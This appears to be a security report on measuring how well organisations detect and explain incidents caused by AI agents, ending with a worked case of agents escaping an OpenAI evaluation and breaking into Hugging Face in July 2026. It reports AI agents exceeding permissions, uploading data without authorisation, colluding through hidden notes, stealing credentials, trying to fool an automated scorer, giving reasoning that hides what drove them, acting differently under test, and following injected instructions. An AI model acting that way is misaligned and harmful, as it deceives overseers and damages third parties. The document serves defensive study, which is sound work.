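Readers could identify the instruction in only ten of the 50 alerts, so at most ten alerts answered every question. This is the most useful result, and the 65% figure doesn't show it. The logs may be the cause, since an alert can't include an instruction that nobody recorded. In that case, the alert should include a note that the instruction is missing. The question still counts as unanswered, but the responder won't spend time looking for a record that doesn't exist.

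Counting filled-in fields takes much less work than asking reviewers, but it works as badly for alerts as for logs. The short alert has an account name, a reason and a severity, so it would get full marks.

### Fidelity

An alert can contain answers to all six questions and still give the wrong reason for why it was raised. Fidelity measures whether the stated reasons are the ones that produced the alert. It is nearly automatic for a detector with fixed rules, such as AgentSpy's, because the alert names the rule that matched. Fidelity becomes a problem when a statistical model produces a score and separate software, often a language model, writes the explanation afterwards.

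The basic test is to remove a piece of evidence, run the detector again and see whether the alert still fires. Suppose a detector that fires at 0.80 or above gives the purchasing agent's session a score of 0.91, and its alert cites three reasons.

| Evidence removed | Cited in the alert? | New score | Does the alert still fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading customer records | Yes | 0.55 | No |
| Emailing an unknown address | Yes | 0.70 | No |
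| Unusually long session | Yes | 0.90 | Yes |
| Opening an outside web page | No | 0.62 | No |

Two of the three reasons the alert cited mattered, but the length of the session did not. The alert also left out the web page, one of the three reasons that did matter. Measuring fidelity therefore requires two figures, the share of cited reasons that mattered and the share of reasons that mattered which the alert cited. Here both are 67%. Leaving out the web page is worse than including the session length, since the web page is what would lead a responder to suspect a prompt injection.

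Removing one piece of evidence at a time can mislead. If the agent read customer records through two different tools, and either read alone would have set off the alert, the alert still fires when one is removed, so both look irrelevant. The tester should therefore also remove all the cited evidence together, and then run the detector on the cited evidence alone. Deleting a call can also leave a session that no agent would produce, such as one where the agent emails an attachment it never obtained, and the detector may react to that. Replacing the call with an ordinary one is usually safer.

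If the detector is a language model, its answers vary from run to run. Suppose the alert fires in 19 of 20 runs when the input includes a piece of evidence and in 6 of 20 when it doesn't. The evidence clearly matters, but a tester who compared one run of each kind would see no difference about a third of the time.

Counterfactual explanations suit this test. They state what would have changed the result, for example that the alert would have had a lower priority if the address had not been on a list of known threats. Anyone with access to the detector can make that change and check whether the priority drops.

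An explanation can have high fidelity and still be wrong. In one of Banstola and colleagues' cases, an alert about a Windows machine included a link to a known malware sample, only as background. The assistant reported the malware as though it were on the machine and called the activity malicious. The supposed infection may well have been the real reason for its verdict, so the explanation could score perfectly on a removal test. Only a comparison with the facts would reveal the error.

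### A trial of usefulness

Usefulness is the change in correct decisions and in decision time when responders see the explanation. The only convincing way to measure it is a randomised trial, because responders who choose when to read explanations will choose them for particular kinds of alert. A trial could run as follows:

1. The organisation collects 50 past alerts, ten real and 40 false, and establishes the right decision for each. The false alerts must come with the explanations the system would actually produce for them, including persuasive ones.
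2. It decides in advance what it will compare, which here is decisions on real alerts, decisions on false alerts and mean decision time.
3. It randomly assigns 40 responders to two groups of 20.
4. Both groups see the same alerts, in random order, with the same severity and the same access to logs. Only one group sees the explanations.
5. Each responder either accepts an alert as a real incident or dismisses it, and the software records the decision and the time.

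Each group makes 1,000 decisions, 200 on real alerts and 800 on false ones. Suppose these are the results:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Real alerts accepted | 160 of 200 (80%) | 176 of 200 (88%) |
| False alerts accepted | 160 of 800 (20%) | 240 of 800 (30%) |
| Correct decisions | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | 736 of 1,000 (73.6%) |
| Mean decision time | 6 minutes | 4 minutes |

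The explanation makes responders a third faster but 6.4 percentage points less accurate, and more likely to believe any alert, true or false. If each accepted false alert leads to an hour of wasted investigation, the group without explanations uses 6,000 minutes on decisions and 9,600 on false leads, or 15,600 in total. The group with explanations uses 4,000 and 14,400, or 18,400 in total, so it uses more time overall despite deciding faster.

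It also catches 16 more real incidents, each requiring 175 extra minutes, which many organisations would gladly accept. But a fifth of the alerts in the trial were real, and in practice the share may be far lower. With 100 real alerts in 10,000, the same behaviour would catch eight more real incidents and have responders investigate 990 more false alerts. Each extra incident caught would then require about 82 hours. An organisation should report the results for real and false alerts separately, so that anyone can recalculate them for their own mix of alerts.

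The 1,000 decisions in each group are also not independent, because each responder makes 50 of them and one responder's gullibility can affect all 50. The analysis should calculate one figure per responder and compare the 20 figures from each group.

### What happened when people ran such trials

The most instructive trial took place outside security. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) gave three professional fraud analysts real online purchases to approve, reject or pass to a senior colleague. Some purchases came with a model's risk score, and some with a score and a list of the six features that had influenced it most. In two placebo conditions, the list held random features or irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase. Each condition had 500 purchases.

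| What the analysts saw | Mean decision time | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 79 seconds | 77% |
| Details and score | 51 seconds | 82% |
| Details, score and genuine explanation (three methods) | 58 to 67 seconds | 81% to 83% |
| Details, score and random explanation | 56 seconds | 83% |
| Details, score and irrelevant explanation | 62 seconds | 81% |

The score helped the analysts, but the genuine explanations slowed them down without improving their decisions, and did no better than the random ones. Yet the analysts felt better informed, and said they were sure of their decision between 27% and 36% of the time with a genuine explanation, compared with 24% with the score alone. Asking responders whether they like an explanation therefore can't replace a trial. Only three analysts took part, and they went through the stages in a fixed order, so practice may explain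 some of the differences in speed.

An earlier experiment with the same analysts found that explanations improved accuracy. It weighted all errors equally and used equal numbers of fraudulent and honest purchases, whereas about 15% of purchases in the real queue were fraudulent. This is a good reason to run a trial with a realistic share of false alerts, even though such a trial needs many more alerts to include enough real ones.

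Trials with security alerts have been more encouraging, but they are small or lack the right comparison. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant that suggests which information to look at and shows evidence for and against each type of attack, without recommending an answer. With a single set of suggestions, thirteen people with no security experience classified alerts 21.1% more accurately and 24% faster. A longer exchange with the assistant did not improve their accuracy.

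*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) tested four styles of explanation on 12 analysts and 12 graduate students. Participants judged 65% of alerts correctly with a confidence bar, 71% with a short written rationale, 78% with a counterfactual and 82% with a confidence bar that opened to show a rationale. The written rationale was the quickest to use, but novices tended to trust it too much. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show that any style is better than a bare alert. Rajhans works for a security vendor.

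### Agreement between responders

If an alert explains itself well, two competent people who read it should usually reach the same decision. The plain percentage of agreement overstates how well this works, because two people who dismiss nearly everything will agree most of the time without reading anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of alerts on which they agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each made the same number of each decision at random. Suppose two responders judge the same 100 alerts:

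| | Second accepts | Second dismisses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First accepts | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| First dismisses | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The responders agree on 85 of the 100 alerts, so pₒ is 0.85. By chance, both would accept 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5% of alerts and both would dismiss 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5%, so pₑ is 0.60. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60) = 0.625, which means the responders achieved 62.5% of the agreement possible beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

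Banstola and colleagues used kappa to check their own judgements of how analysts had used the assistant's drafts. Two researchers independently made 2,340 yes-or-no judgements and agreed on 99.23% of them. Kappa was 0.965, which implies that chance alone would have given about 78% agreement.

An organisation can compare kappa for alerts with and without explanations, as long as it uses the same mix of alerts for both. When nearly all alerts are false, chance agreement is so high that a few disagreements can bring kappa close to zero. Kappa also measures only consistency, so it is 1 even if a persuasive explanation leads both responders to the same wrong answer every time.

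Responders may also agree on the correct decision without being able to explain it. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, 2026) showed 12 security team employees real alarms from their own systems. The employees made the correct decision in 83% of cases but rarely gave a correct justification. An analyst who is right by instinct can close a false alarm, but may struggle to tell a colleague which credentials to revoke. A trial should therefore record participants' answers to the six questions as well as their decisions.

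### Explanations written by language models

Language models now write many of the explanations that analysts read. The largest trial in this field, reported in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), tested a Microsoft AI agent. In the trial, 167 security analysts each judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group saw the agent's verdict and a short rationale, and a control group saw neither. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono introduced errors by reversing some verdicts and attaching plausible rationales, some of them written for similar emails.

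| Agent's verdict | Control analysts who reached the same verdict | Analysts with the agent who did |
|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | 82% | 88% |
| "Malicious", wrong | 48% | 54% |
| "Not malicious", correct | 65% | 86% |
| "Not malicious", wrong | 17% | 46% |

The differences in the first two rows could easily be due to chance, but those in the last two are large. When the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, analysts who saw its verdict and rationale missed the attack almost three times as often.

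Suppose the agent clears 1,000 emails, of which 950 are harmless, the same proportion as in the trial. At the trial's rates, seeing the agent's output raises the analysts' correct decisions from 66% to 84%, but it also raises the number of attacks they miss from about nine to 23. A single accuracy figure would hide the increase in missed attacks. The analysts saw the verdict and the rationale together, so the trial can't show how much of either effect came from the explanation. Bono concludes that analysts shouldn't spend time on emails the agent has cleared. That makes sense if the agent is very accurate, but it removes the last chance to catch the agent's mistakes.

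Thurner and colleagues' interviewees had anticipated this problem. They rated over-reliance the most serious of five risks, and one warned that a model can give plausible reasons for a wrong answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a review of research on people working with AI advice in general, concludes that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the output is much easier than doing the task alone. Asking people to decide before they see the advice also reduces over-reliance.

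Banstola and colleagues' experience fits that account. At first their assistant reported its search results as text. The text was correct, but analysts used the assistant for only three alerts in about four weeks, and one analyst insisted on repeating the searches by hand. The researchers then had the software attach a screenshot of each source, which the model couldn't fabricate because it produced only text. Analysts brought the assistant another 105 alerts over the next nine weeks. The most likely reason for the increase is that a screenshot takes seconds to check, though this was not a controlled comparison.

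The analysts kept at least part of the assistant's text in 91% of cases, but its verdict in only 67% and its recommendation in 69%. Measuring usefulness by how much of the text analysts reuse would therefore overestimate how far they trusted the assistant's judgement. The assistant also once named a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. Nothing in the draft distinguished the address from a genuine finding, and the analyst discovered the problem only by asking where it had come from. This was the only known fabrication in 108 reports, but there may have been more, since nobody checked every statement.

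A model's explanation is also limited by the evidence it collects. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested five common ways of using language models to judge alerts when the model had to find the evidence itself. Missed attacks were strongly associated with failures to retrieve evidence. Asking the model to review its answer in the same conversation sometimes added new errors. A redesigned system had to state a definite conclusion for a separate reviewer to examine, and needed stronger evidence to close an alert. The share of attacks missed fell from 40.4% to 3.1%. An explanation that lists what the model searched, as well as what it found, would let a responder notice missing evidence.

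### The agent's own account

Many agents write out their reasoning as they work, and an alert could quote it. The strong argument for doing so is that this text may be the only record of what the agent was trying to do. Bühler and colleagues mention a case that OpenAI disclosed, in which an agent that already had the right data uploaded it to a public website without permission. The agent did this only to get a web address that its browser tool could cite, but from the outside it looks like data theft. The upload was still unauthorised, but a responder who knows its purpose will look for a badly designed task instead of an intruder. The agent also writes its reasoning before anyone starts investigating, and the text takes almost no effort to include.

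But this account can leave things out. When the tampered skill's script uploaded private keys, for instance, the agent's record contained only one successful command. Bühler and colleagues say the record is evidence only to the extent that the agent cooperates. An attacker can also exploit this by using hostile text to dictate both what the agent does and the reason it gives.

An agent's account can also be false when no attacker is involved. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and gave reasons that didn't mention the pattern. Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025 by slipping hints into questions. When its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.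 Both tests used older models, and current ones may do better or worse. An organisation can apply the removal test for fidelity to its own agents instead of the detector, by adding or removing an instruction and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes and whether its reasoning mentions the instruction.

Defenders of quoting the agent reply that an explanation can be useful without being complete. In the case of the stolen keys, the agent might write that it is running a script to refresh a cache, as its instructions require. That describes the script poorly, but it names the script and points to the instructions. A responder who opens both will find the upload within minutes. Without the quote, they might have to start with thousands of system events.

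The reply is convincing when responders use the agent's account to decide where to look, but not when they treat it as a reason to stop looking. Bono's analysts missed 46% of the attacks in that second situation. An alert should therefore label the agent's reasoning as the agent's own claim and show the independent log of its actions beside it. Responders should need evidence from that log to close the alert, however sensible the agent's reasons sound.

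## Testing the measures with planted events

Real incidents provide only a few cases for measuring detection, and only those that somebody found. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 hacking tests in which Claude models could have reached the internet. The review found three break-ins at real organisations. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three, and neither had noticed anything, so their own incident statistics would have shown no incident. The count also depended on which transcripts Anthropic searched. According to SecurityWeek, the first review missed a separate batch that contained a fourth break-in.

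A planted event is a harmless, prearranged imitation of an unauthorised action. The person who plants it knows exactly when it started and how many events there are in total, including those nobody detects. The US cybersecurity agency CISA uses this approach against whole networks, in long, unannounced simulations of state-backed hackers that measure how long such intruders could stay in a network. Planted events also expose broken controls. In a proposal summarised in tl;dr sec's *Hugging Face's Incident Report, Context Bombs, AI does Cryptanalysis*, Phil Venables recommends injecting synthetic events continuously, because a broken control looks just like a working one until something tests it.

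### The procedure

1. Choose the classes of incident to test, starting with those that would do the most damage.
2. Write several harmless events for each class. For each event, note the calls it makes, the rule it appears to break and the right response.
3. Set stopping rules. An event ends after a fixed time, such as 72 hours. It ends at once if it touches anything outside its list of targets, if a real incident begins, or if responders are about to shut down something important.
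4. Pick start times at random, including nights and weekends, and tell only two or three people.
5. Run the events and record the time of every planted call.
6. Match alerts to events by the same rule as for real incidents.
7. Compute the four measures.
8. Remove everything the events left behind.

The table gives some events that a company could plant.

| Class | Planted event | Why it is harmless |
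|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Text on a test page tells the purchasing agent to email a customer record to an outside address | The customer is fictional and the company owns the mailbox |
| Excessive permission | The reporting agent's account changes a salary | The employee is fictional and payroll skips the entry |
| Misconduct by the agent | The coding agent's account reads a private key outside its project | The key opens nothing |
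| Delayed action | An agent's account installs an hourly job | The job adds one line to a local file |

A tester can have a script make forbidden calls under the agent's account, or put hostile text where a live agent will read it. A script always makes its calls, but a live agent may ignore the text. In Bühler and colleagues' tests, the agent carried out the attack in 18 of 25 runs. At that rate, 60 hostile texts would lead to about 43 unauthorised actions, and the tester could measure detection only on those 43. The other 17 would help measure how well the agent resists attacks.

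However, scripts are less realistic. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that their synthetic agents reproduced only the traces their detector looks for, not the full behaviour of real agents. A detector that relies on an agent's written reasoning would have no text to analyse in a scripted event. Using scripts for most events and live agents for a few full rehearsals is probably best.

Responders need a way to find out that an incident is a drill before they call the police or wake the chief executive. But if they can ask about any alert, they will ask about every alert. A workable rule is that they must declare an incident, which fixes the time of recognition, before someone who knows about the drills tells them whether it is one.

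### Computing the four measures from a drill

The tester can calculate time to first alert and dwell time from the record, because it includes F. For logging coverage, the tester looks up every planted call in the central log. If 60 events include five calls each and the log has complete records of 264 of the 300 calls, coverage is 88%. This is a fair estimate for all calls only if the tester spread the events over agents and machines roughly in proportion to the number of calls they make. The estimate also leaves out agents that nobody knows about, unless the tester secretly sets up an unregistered one.

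To measure explainability, reviewers answer the six questions from each alert as before. The tester wrote the events and can therefore mark the answers without investigating.

The measures can differ widely for the same events. *Picus Research Finds Defenses Block Only 37% of Post-Compromise Attacker Actions* (2026), published by Picus Security, which sells attack simulations, reports that the company's customers logged 58% of simulated attacks but generated alerts for only 14%. If every alert came from a logged attack, about three-quarters of the logged attacks raised no alert.

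Security teams may also fail to act on alerts. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes CISA's tests of two unnamed organisations. At the water organisation, three employees clicked on a malicious link, and the security team isolated their computers after 2, 10 and 20 minutes. At the government organisation, CISA's testers got into the security team's email and could see alerts about their own activity arriving, but nobody acted on them. Thousands of false positives, some with a higher severity, had buried the real alerts. IT Pro's *The perfect SOC* adds that staff closed one alert as a false positive because they couldn't work out who owned the server. The government organisation therefore had a time to first alert for some of the activity, but its staff didn't recognise the activity as an attack.

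The water organisation's quick response ended the attack before CISA could test anything further in. Insiders who knew about the test then gave CISA's team the access it would have had if nobody had noticed. The team got as far as a gateway to the industrial systems before the defenders detected it again. A drill that stops at the first detection tests only the first step of an attack, so it is worth starting some events from a later step, and the record should note which ones.

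After a test, the tester should end the agent's session and remove any planted instructions from its memory and startup files, where they can survive after the session ends, as AgentWorm's did. The tester should also revoke the decoy credentials, delete scheduled jobs and label the planted records in the log. Without labels, planted events could be counted in the incident statistics, or a detector could learn to treat them as normal behaviour.

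### Keeping a drill from becoming an incident

In the tests that Anthropic reviewed, Claude's prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the tests. One fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. In four runs, Claude broke into the real company and obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another test, it published a malicious package to a public software registry. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it.

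These were tests of hacking ability, but the same mistake could turn any drill with a live agent into a real attack. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out practices that it now requires of outside testers, and most of them suit drills:

- The test environment has no internet access by default, and the tester verifies this before every evaluation.
- Before the test, the model tries to escape from the environment under close human supervision, ideally inside a second sealed environment.
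- The prompt lists what is in and out of scope, phrased as instructions. "You should not access the internet" remains valid if the network is misconfigured, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false, and may lead the agent to take real systems for simulated ones.
- The tester confirms that the task is possible, since agents often look for other routes when a target is offline.
- A monitor that knows the scope follows the run live, ends it if the agent goes outside the scope, and alerts a person.

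A drill in production has to pass through the real logs and detectors, so an organisation can't seal those systems off completely. It can still block the test agent's outside connections, use only mailboxes and servers it owns, and check that no fictional company in the drill has the name of a real one. A good first step is to run a script on the test machine that tries to reach a harmless outside address, and to cancel the drill if it succeeds. The instructions about scope don't need to mention the drill.

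### How much a clean result proves

Suppose an organisation plants 60 events and detects all of them. If its true miss rate were 5%, the chance of this happening would be 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. A miss rate of 5% or more is therefore unlikely, but one of 3% or 4% is quite possible. The highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence after *n* events without a miss is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

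| Planted events, all detected | Miss rate may be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

A single miss among the 60 raises the limit from 4.9% to 7.7%.

The limit applies to the mix of events in the drill. If the 60 events include ten from each of six classes, the organisation can only say that the miss rate for any one class, such as prompt injections, is below 26%. The calculation also assumes that the events are independent. If the tester ran five events on each of 12 machines, and a broken sensor would hide all five, the drill is closer to 12 independent events than to 60, and the limit is about 22%.

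The test also needs a time limit for counting an event as detected. An organisation that detects all 60 events within 72 hours hasn't shown that it would detect any of them within one hour.

### Events still undetected when the drill ends

Leaving undetected events out of the average is the simplest way to treat them, but it makes a bad result look good. Suppose a tester starts ten events during a drill. Five trigger alerts, after 1, 2, 5, 12 and 30 hours. The other five are still undetected when the drill ends, 10, 24, 48, 48 and 72 hours after they started. The mean time to first alert for the detected events is 10 hours, although half the events produced no alert during the drill.

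Treating each undetected event as if it had triggered an alert at the end of the drill raises the mean to about 25 hours. This is still too low, because the true times for those events are longer than the times entered.

Medical researchers use the Kaplan–Meier method when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. Applied to planted events, the method counts an event that went undetected for 24 hours as undetected up to that point, then drops it from the calculation. At each alert, it multiplies the share still undetected by the fraction of the remaining events that did not set off an alert at that time.

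| Hours since start | Events still undetected and under observation | Alerts | Share still undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 = 90% |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 90% × 8/9 = 80% |
| 5 | 8 | 1 | 80% × 7/8 = 70% |
| 12 | 6 | 1 | 70% × 5/6 = 58% |
| 30 | 4 | 1 | 58% × 3/4 = 44% |

The number of events under observation falls from eight to six between the third and fourth rows because one event set off an alert at 5 hours and another stopped being observed at 10 hours without an alert. The share still undetected first falls below half at 30 hours, so the median time to first alert is 30 hours, three times the misleading average. The organisation can also report that it detects an estimated 42% of such events within a day.

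With ten events, these figures are rough. By one standard method, the 95% confidence interval for the 44% runs from about 12% to 73%. If the share never falls to half, the median can't be calculated, and the report should list it as "more than 72 hours", or more than however long the tester observed the events.

The method assumes that the reason an observation ended is unrelated to how hard the event was to detect. This assumption holds if the drill ran out of time and the start times were random. It fails if the tester plants the stealthiest events last, or withdraws events early because they are too successful. The easiest precaution is to keep observing for the full 72 hours after the last event starts. The same table works for dwell time, with recognitions in place of alerts.

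### Shared exercises

Some organisations run the same simulated attack against many security products or services. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, runs the best-known tests of this kind, the ATT&CK Evaluations. Its testers imitate a known group of hackers step by step and record what each participant reports.

In one round, MITRE (2024) measured how quickly 11 companies that monitor customers' systems detected attacks using the methods of a Chinese espionage group and of a ransomware gang's affiliate. According to Palo Alto Networks, which took part, the test lasted five days, and participants didn't know in advance whom MITRE would imitate and weren't allowed to block or repair anything. MITRE assessed 43 small steps, according to Bitdefender, and calculated each participant's mean time to detect. CrowdStrike advertises the fastest time, 4 minutes, and Field Effect (2026) reports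 its own time as 11 minutes. The teams knew a test was under way, so these times are closer to the best they can do than to their usual performance.

The better-known Enterprise round tests products. MITRE (2025) imitated the criminal group Scattered Spider and the Chinese espionage group Mustang Panda, and included attacks on cloud systems for the first time. It assigned each step one of five grades. According to Sophos, the highest grade requires an alert that identifies the attacker's technique.

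MITRE publishes no scores or rankings, so any "100% detection" figure in an advertisement comes from someone else. Such figures can mislead. IT-Administrator's *EDR und XDR* explains that one step in the 2021 round could produce several detections, so dividing detections by steps could give more than 100%. Months before a test, MITRE also names the hackers it will imitate, and vendors tune their products for them. Vendors can change settings during the test too, although MITRE marks any detection that follows such a change. A high detection rate may also come with too many alerts. Forrester called the volume from some products in the 2024 round "ridiculous".

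*Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the number of vendors in MITRE's Enterprise round fell from 30 in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025, when Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks withdrew. MITRE's chief technology officer conceded that the test may have become too hard. Several large vendors have joined a new British programme, PIVOT, which will publish its first results in January 2027. PIVOT follows each attack to the end to distinguish products that stopped it from those that detected it but let the attacker continue.

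These exercises imitate human hackers. Agent Egress Bench, a set of 197 test cases that tl;dr sec describes, is a closer match for agents. It tests the firewalls and scanners between an agent and the network, using cases such as leaking passwords or hiding commands in encoded text. An optional scoring programme reports containment, false positives, detection and evidence separately. An organisation could draw planted events from these cases.

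### Testing AI responders

If an organisation has AI agents investigate its alerts, its drills test those agents too. In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for such agents by setting up ten cloud computers and attacking them. The AI responder gets a copy of the computer's disk, the alerts and the security scan results, and has to work out what happened and write a plan to repair the damage. Only 30–40% of the attacker's actions could set off alerts, and the rest left traces only on the disk.

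Wang and colleagues tested 23 models on 280 checkpoints. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 79.0% for detection and 65.7% for planning the repair on nine of the ten computers. It refused to work on the tenth. No model found and fixed everything on any computer. GPT-5.5 scored 70.7% for detection but only 36.0% for planning. The models typically proposed the obvious first step, such as stopping a malicious program, but left out replacing the stolen passwords or checking that the fix had worked.

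They were also better at finding malicious files and programs (75.4% on average) than at finding the mechanisms an attacker installs to survive a restart (58.8%). This matters for time to containment, since an incident isn't contained while such a mechanism can still run.

When Wang and colleagues gave the models a general written investigation routine from a professional response team, Claude Opus 4.7's detection of these survival mechanisms rose from 68% to 88%. But the routine lowered another model's detection score by 12 percentage points on one computer, possibly because that model stopped investigating once it had finished the listed steps.

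The strongest current models are newer than those in the test and may well do better. The benchmark grades only how complete an investigation is, not how long it takes, so its scores can't replace a measurement of dwell time. Its design is still worth copying. If each planted event includes some steps that set off alerts and some that don't, the tester can see whether responders, human or AI, look beyond the alert.

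### What planted events miss

A drill covers only attacks that its planner thought of, and small choices can greatly change the result. Help Net Security's *338 million attack simulations reveal the state of enterprise defense* (2026) gives figures from the Picus simulations for Mimikatz, a tool that steals passwords from Windows computers. Defences blocked it 94% of the time when it used its best-known method, 17% when it read other parts of memory and 3% when it read the passwords from the Windows registry. A planner who tested only the first method would report 94%, compared with 38% if all three were tested equally often. These figures measure blocking, but a detector that looks for the best-known version of an attack has the same weakness.

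Teams also tune their detectors to the drill. If the same 60 events run every quarter, the miss rate will fall even if the organisation gets no better at detecting anything else. Someone other than the detectors' builders should therefore write new variants for each drill, and the report should separate first-time events from repeats. Real incidents that the organisation discovered late or by chance are a good source of variants, because they show what its planners did not anticipate.

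Timing can also make results look better than they should, as it did when Canale and Soulis scanned agents that had just started. Random start times avoid this and make it harder for responders to guess that a drill is on, especially if the tester spreads the events over months instead of one week.

Drills can make an organisation look slower at detecting incidents than it is. Real misconduct often breaks something, and the damage attracts attention, as the failed package server did at OpenAI. A planted event is harmless, so it may stay undetected for longer than a real incident would.

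Recent AI models often identify a situation as a possible test, and may then behave differently. A live agent that ignores a planted instruction might have obeyed a real one, and an AI responder might investigate more carefully during a drill. Scripted calls avoid the problem with live agents because they don't depend on a model's behavior. To check whether the AI responder behaves differently during drills, the tester can compare its work on planted events with its work on ordinary alerts from the same weeks.

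## A worked case from the OpenAI and Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Both companies later published dated accounts, and OpenAI let outside researchers read many of the agents' transcripts, so anyone can try to compute the four measures for each company.

### What happened

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI turned off some of its usual safeguards for the test to measure the most the models could do. The agents were not allowed to use the internet, but they could fetch software packages from an internal server.

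OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, so some were probably impossible. Agents that got stuck on the unsolved tasks looked for other ways to pass. They used the package server to leave each other notes, and then to reach the internet. There they found credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed by accident. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

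Hugging Face believes the agents came to steal the test solutions. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation.

The table combines their findings with those of the two companies. Hugging Face published its technical timeline as *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Schneier quotes the timeline's summary, and *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, by the IT company noze, goes through the details. All times are in UTC.

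| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in a training run tries to reach the internet through the package server and fails | OpenAI |
| 26 May, 18:24 | Agents reach the internet through the server. Around this time, an internal team sees internet access that the rules forbid | OpenAI |
| 26 June, 20:15 | Agents obtain administrator rights on the server | OpenAI |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff let the evaluation continue | OpenAI |
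| 5 July, 19:50 | OpenAI opens a security incident, and takes the server offline the same day | OpenAI |
| 7 July | Evaluations resume with a rebuilt server | OpenAI |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again | OpenAI |
| 8 July, evening | Agents set up the main message board for the attack | Wijk and colleagues |
| 9 July, 02:28 | First action that Hugging Face later recovers | Schneier |
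| 10 July, 09:41 | Agents share 14 working Hugging Face user credentials | OpenAI |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face production server gives up its first secrets | OpenAI |
| 11 July, afternoon | About 700 agents are taking part in the attack | Wijk and colleagues |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recovered action | Schneier |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, without knowing whose agents were responsible | Hugging Face |
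| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI flags unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the evaluation | OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part publicly | OpenAI |

The accounts agree on the main dates but differ on some details. The agents' base was a machine belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal. According to noze, they had full control of it at 04:01 on 9 July, but OpenAI's first confirmed time is 11:34. OpenAI also reports that the agents were circulating instructions for breaking into the machine at 03:32, so its confirmed time is probably too late.

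Accounts of the first contact between the companies also seem to conflict, but both can be true. OpenAI says that it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July. It was asking then, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected its own data. Republic World's *OpenAI Misses Week‑Long Breach as Rogue AI Agent Hacks Company Systems*, which carries reporting by Reuters, puts the companies' first communication about the agent's role at around 20 July.

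### Dwell time at Hugging Face

According to noze, the last recovered action came after Hugging Face's security team had cut the agents' network access. Someone must have recognised the incident before that, so 14:14 on 13 July is the latest possible time of recognition. Each figure below is therefore an upper limit on dwell time.

| Clock starts at | Time to 13 July, 14:14 | Question it answers |
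|---|---|---|
| First recovered action, 9 July 02:28 | 4.5 days | How long was the campaign that Hugging Face could reconstruct? |
| Sharing of working user credentials, 10 July 09:41 | 3.2 days | How long were the agents misusing Hugging Face accounts? |
| First secrets from a production server, 11 July 04:38 | 2.4 days | How long were the agents inside Hugging Face's own systems? |

*A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* (skybrian) gives Hugging Face's own figure as "roughly two and a half days inside our infrastructure", which matches the last row. By the default definition, though, the count should start on 10 July, because testing another person's credentials is already unauthorised. The earliest start includes activity on the Modal customer's machine, which Hugging Face could not monitor.

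A later start for the dwell time is harder to defend. Counting from the agents' first command on a production server, at 16:07 on 11 July, would shorten it to 1.9 days, but by then the agents had been sharing Hugging Face's production credentials for 11 hours.

OpenAI's report also describes much earlier activity. On 13 May, an agent used an exposed user credential to search Hugging Face for a missing file, and on 26 May, other agents used exposed credentials to create a repository there. These actions belong in a separate incident record because OpenAI has found no evidence that the 26 May activity was connected to the July intrusion. Including them would move the start to 13 May and give 61 days.

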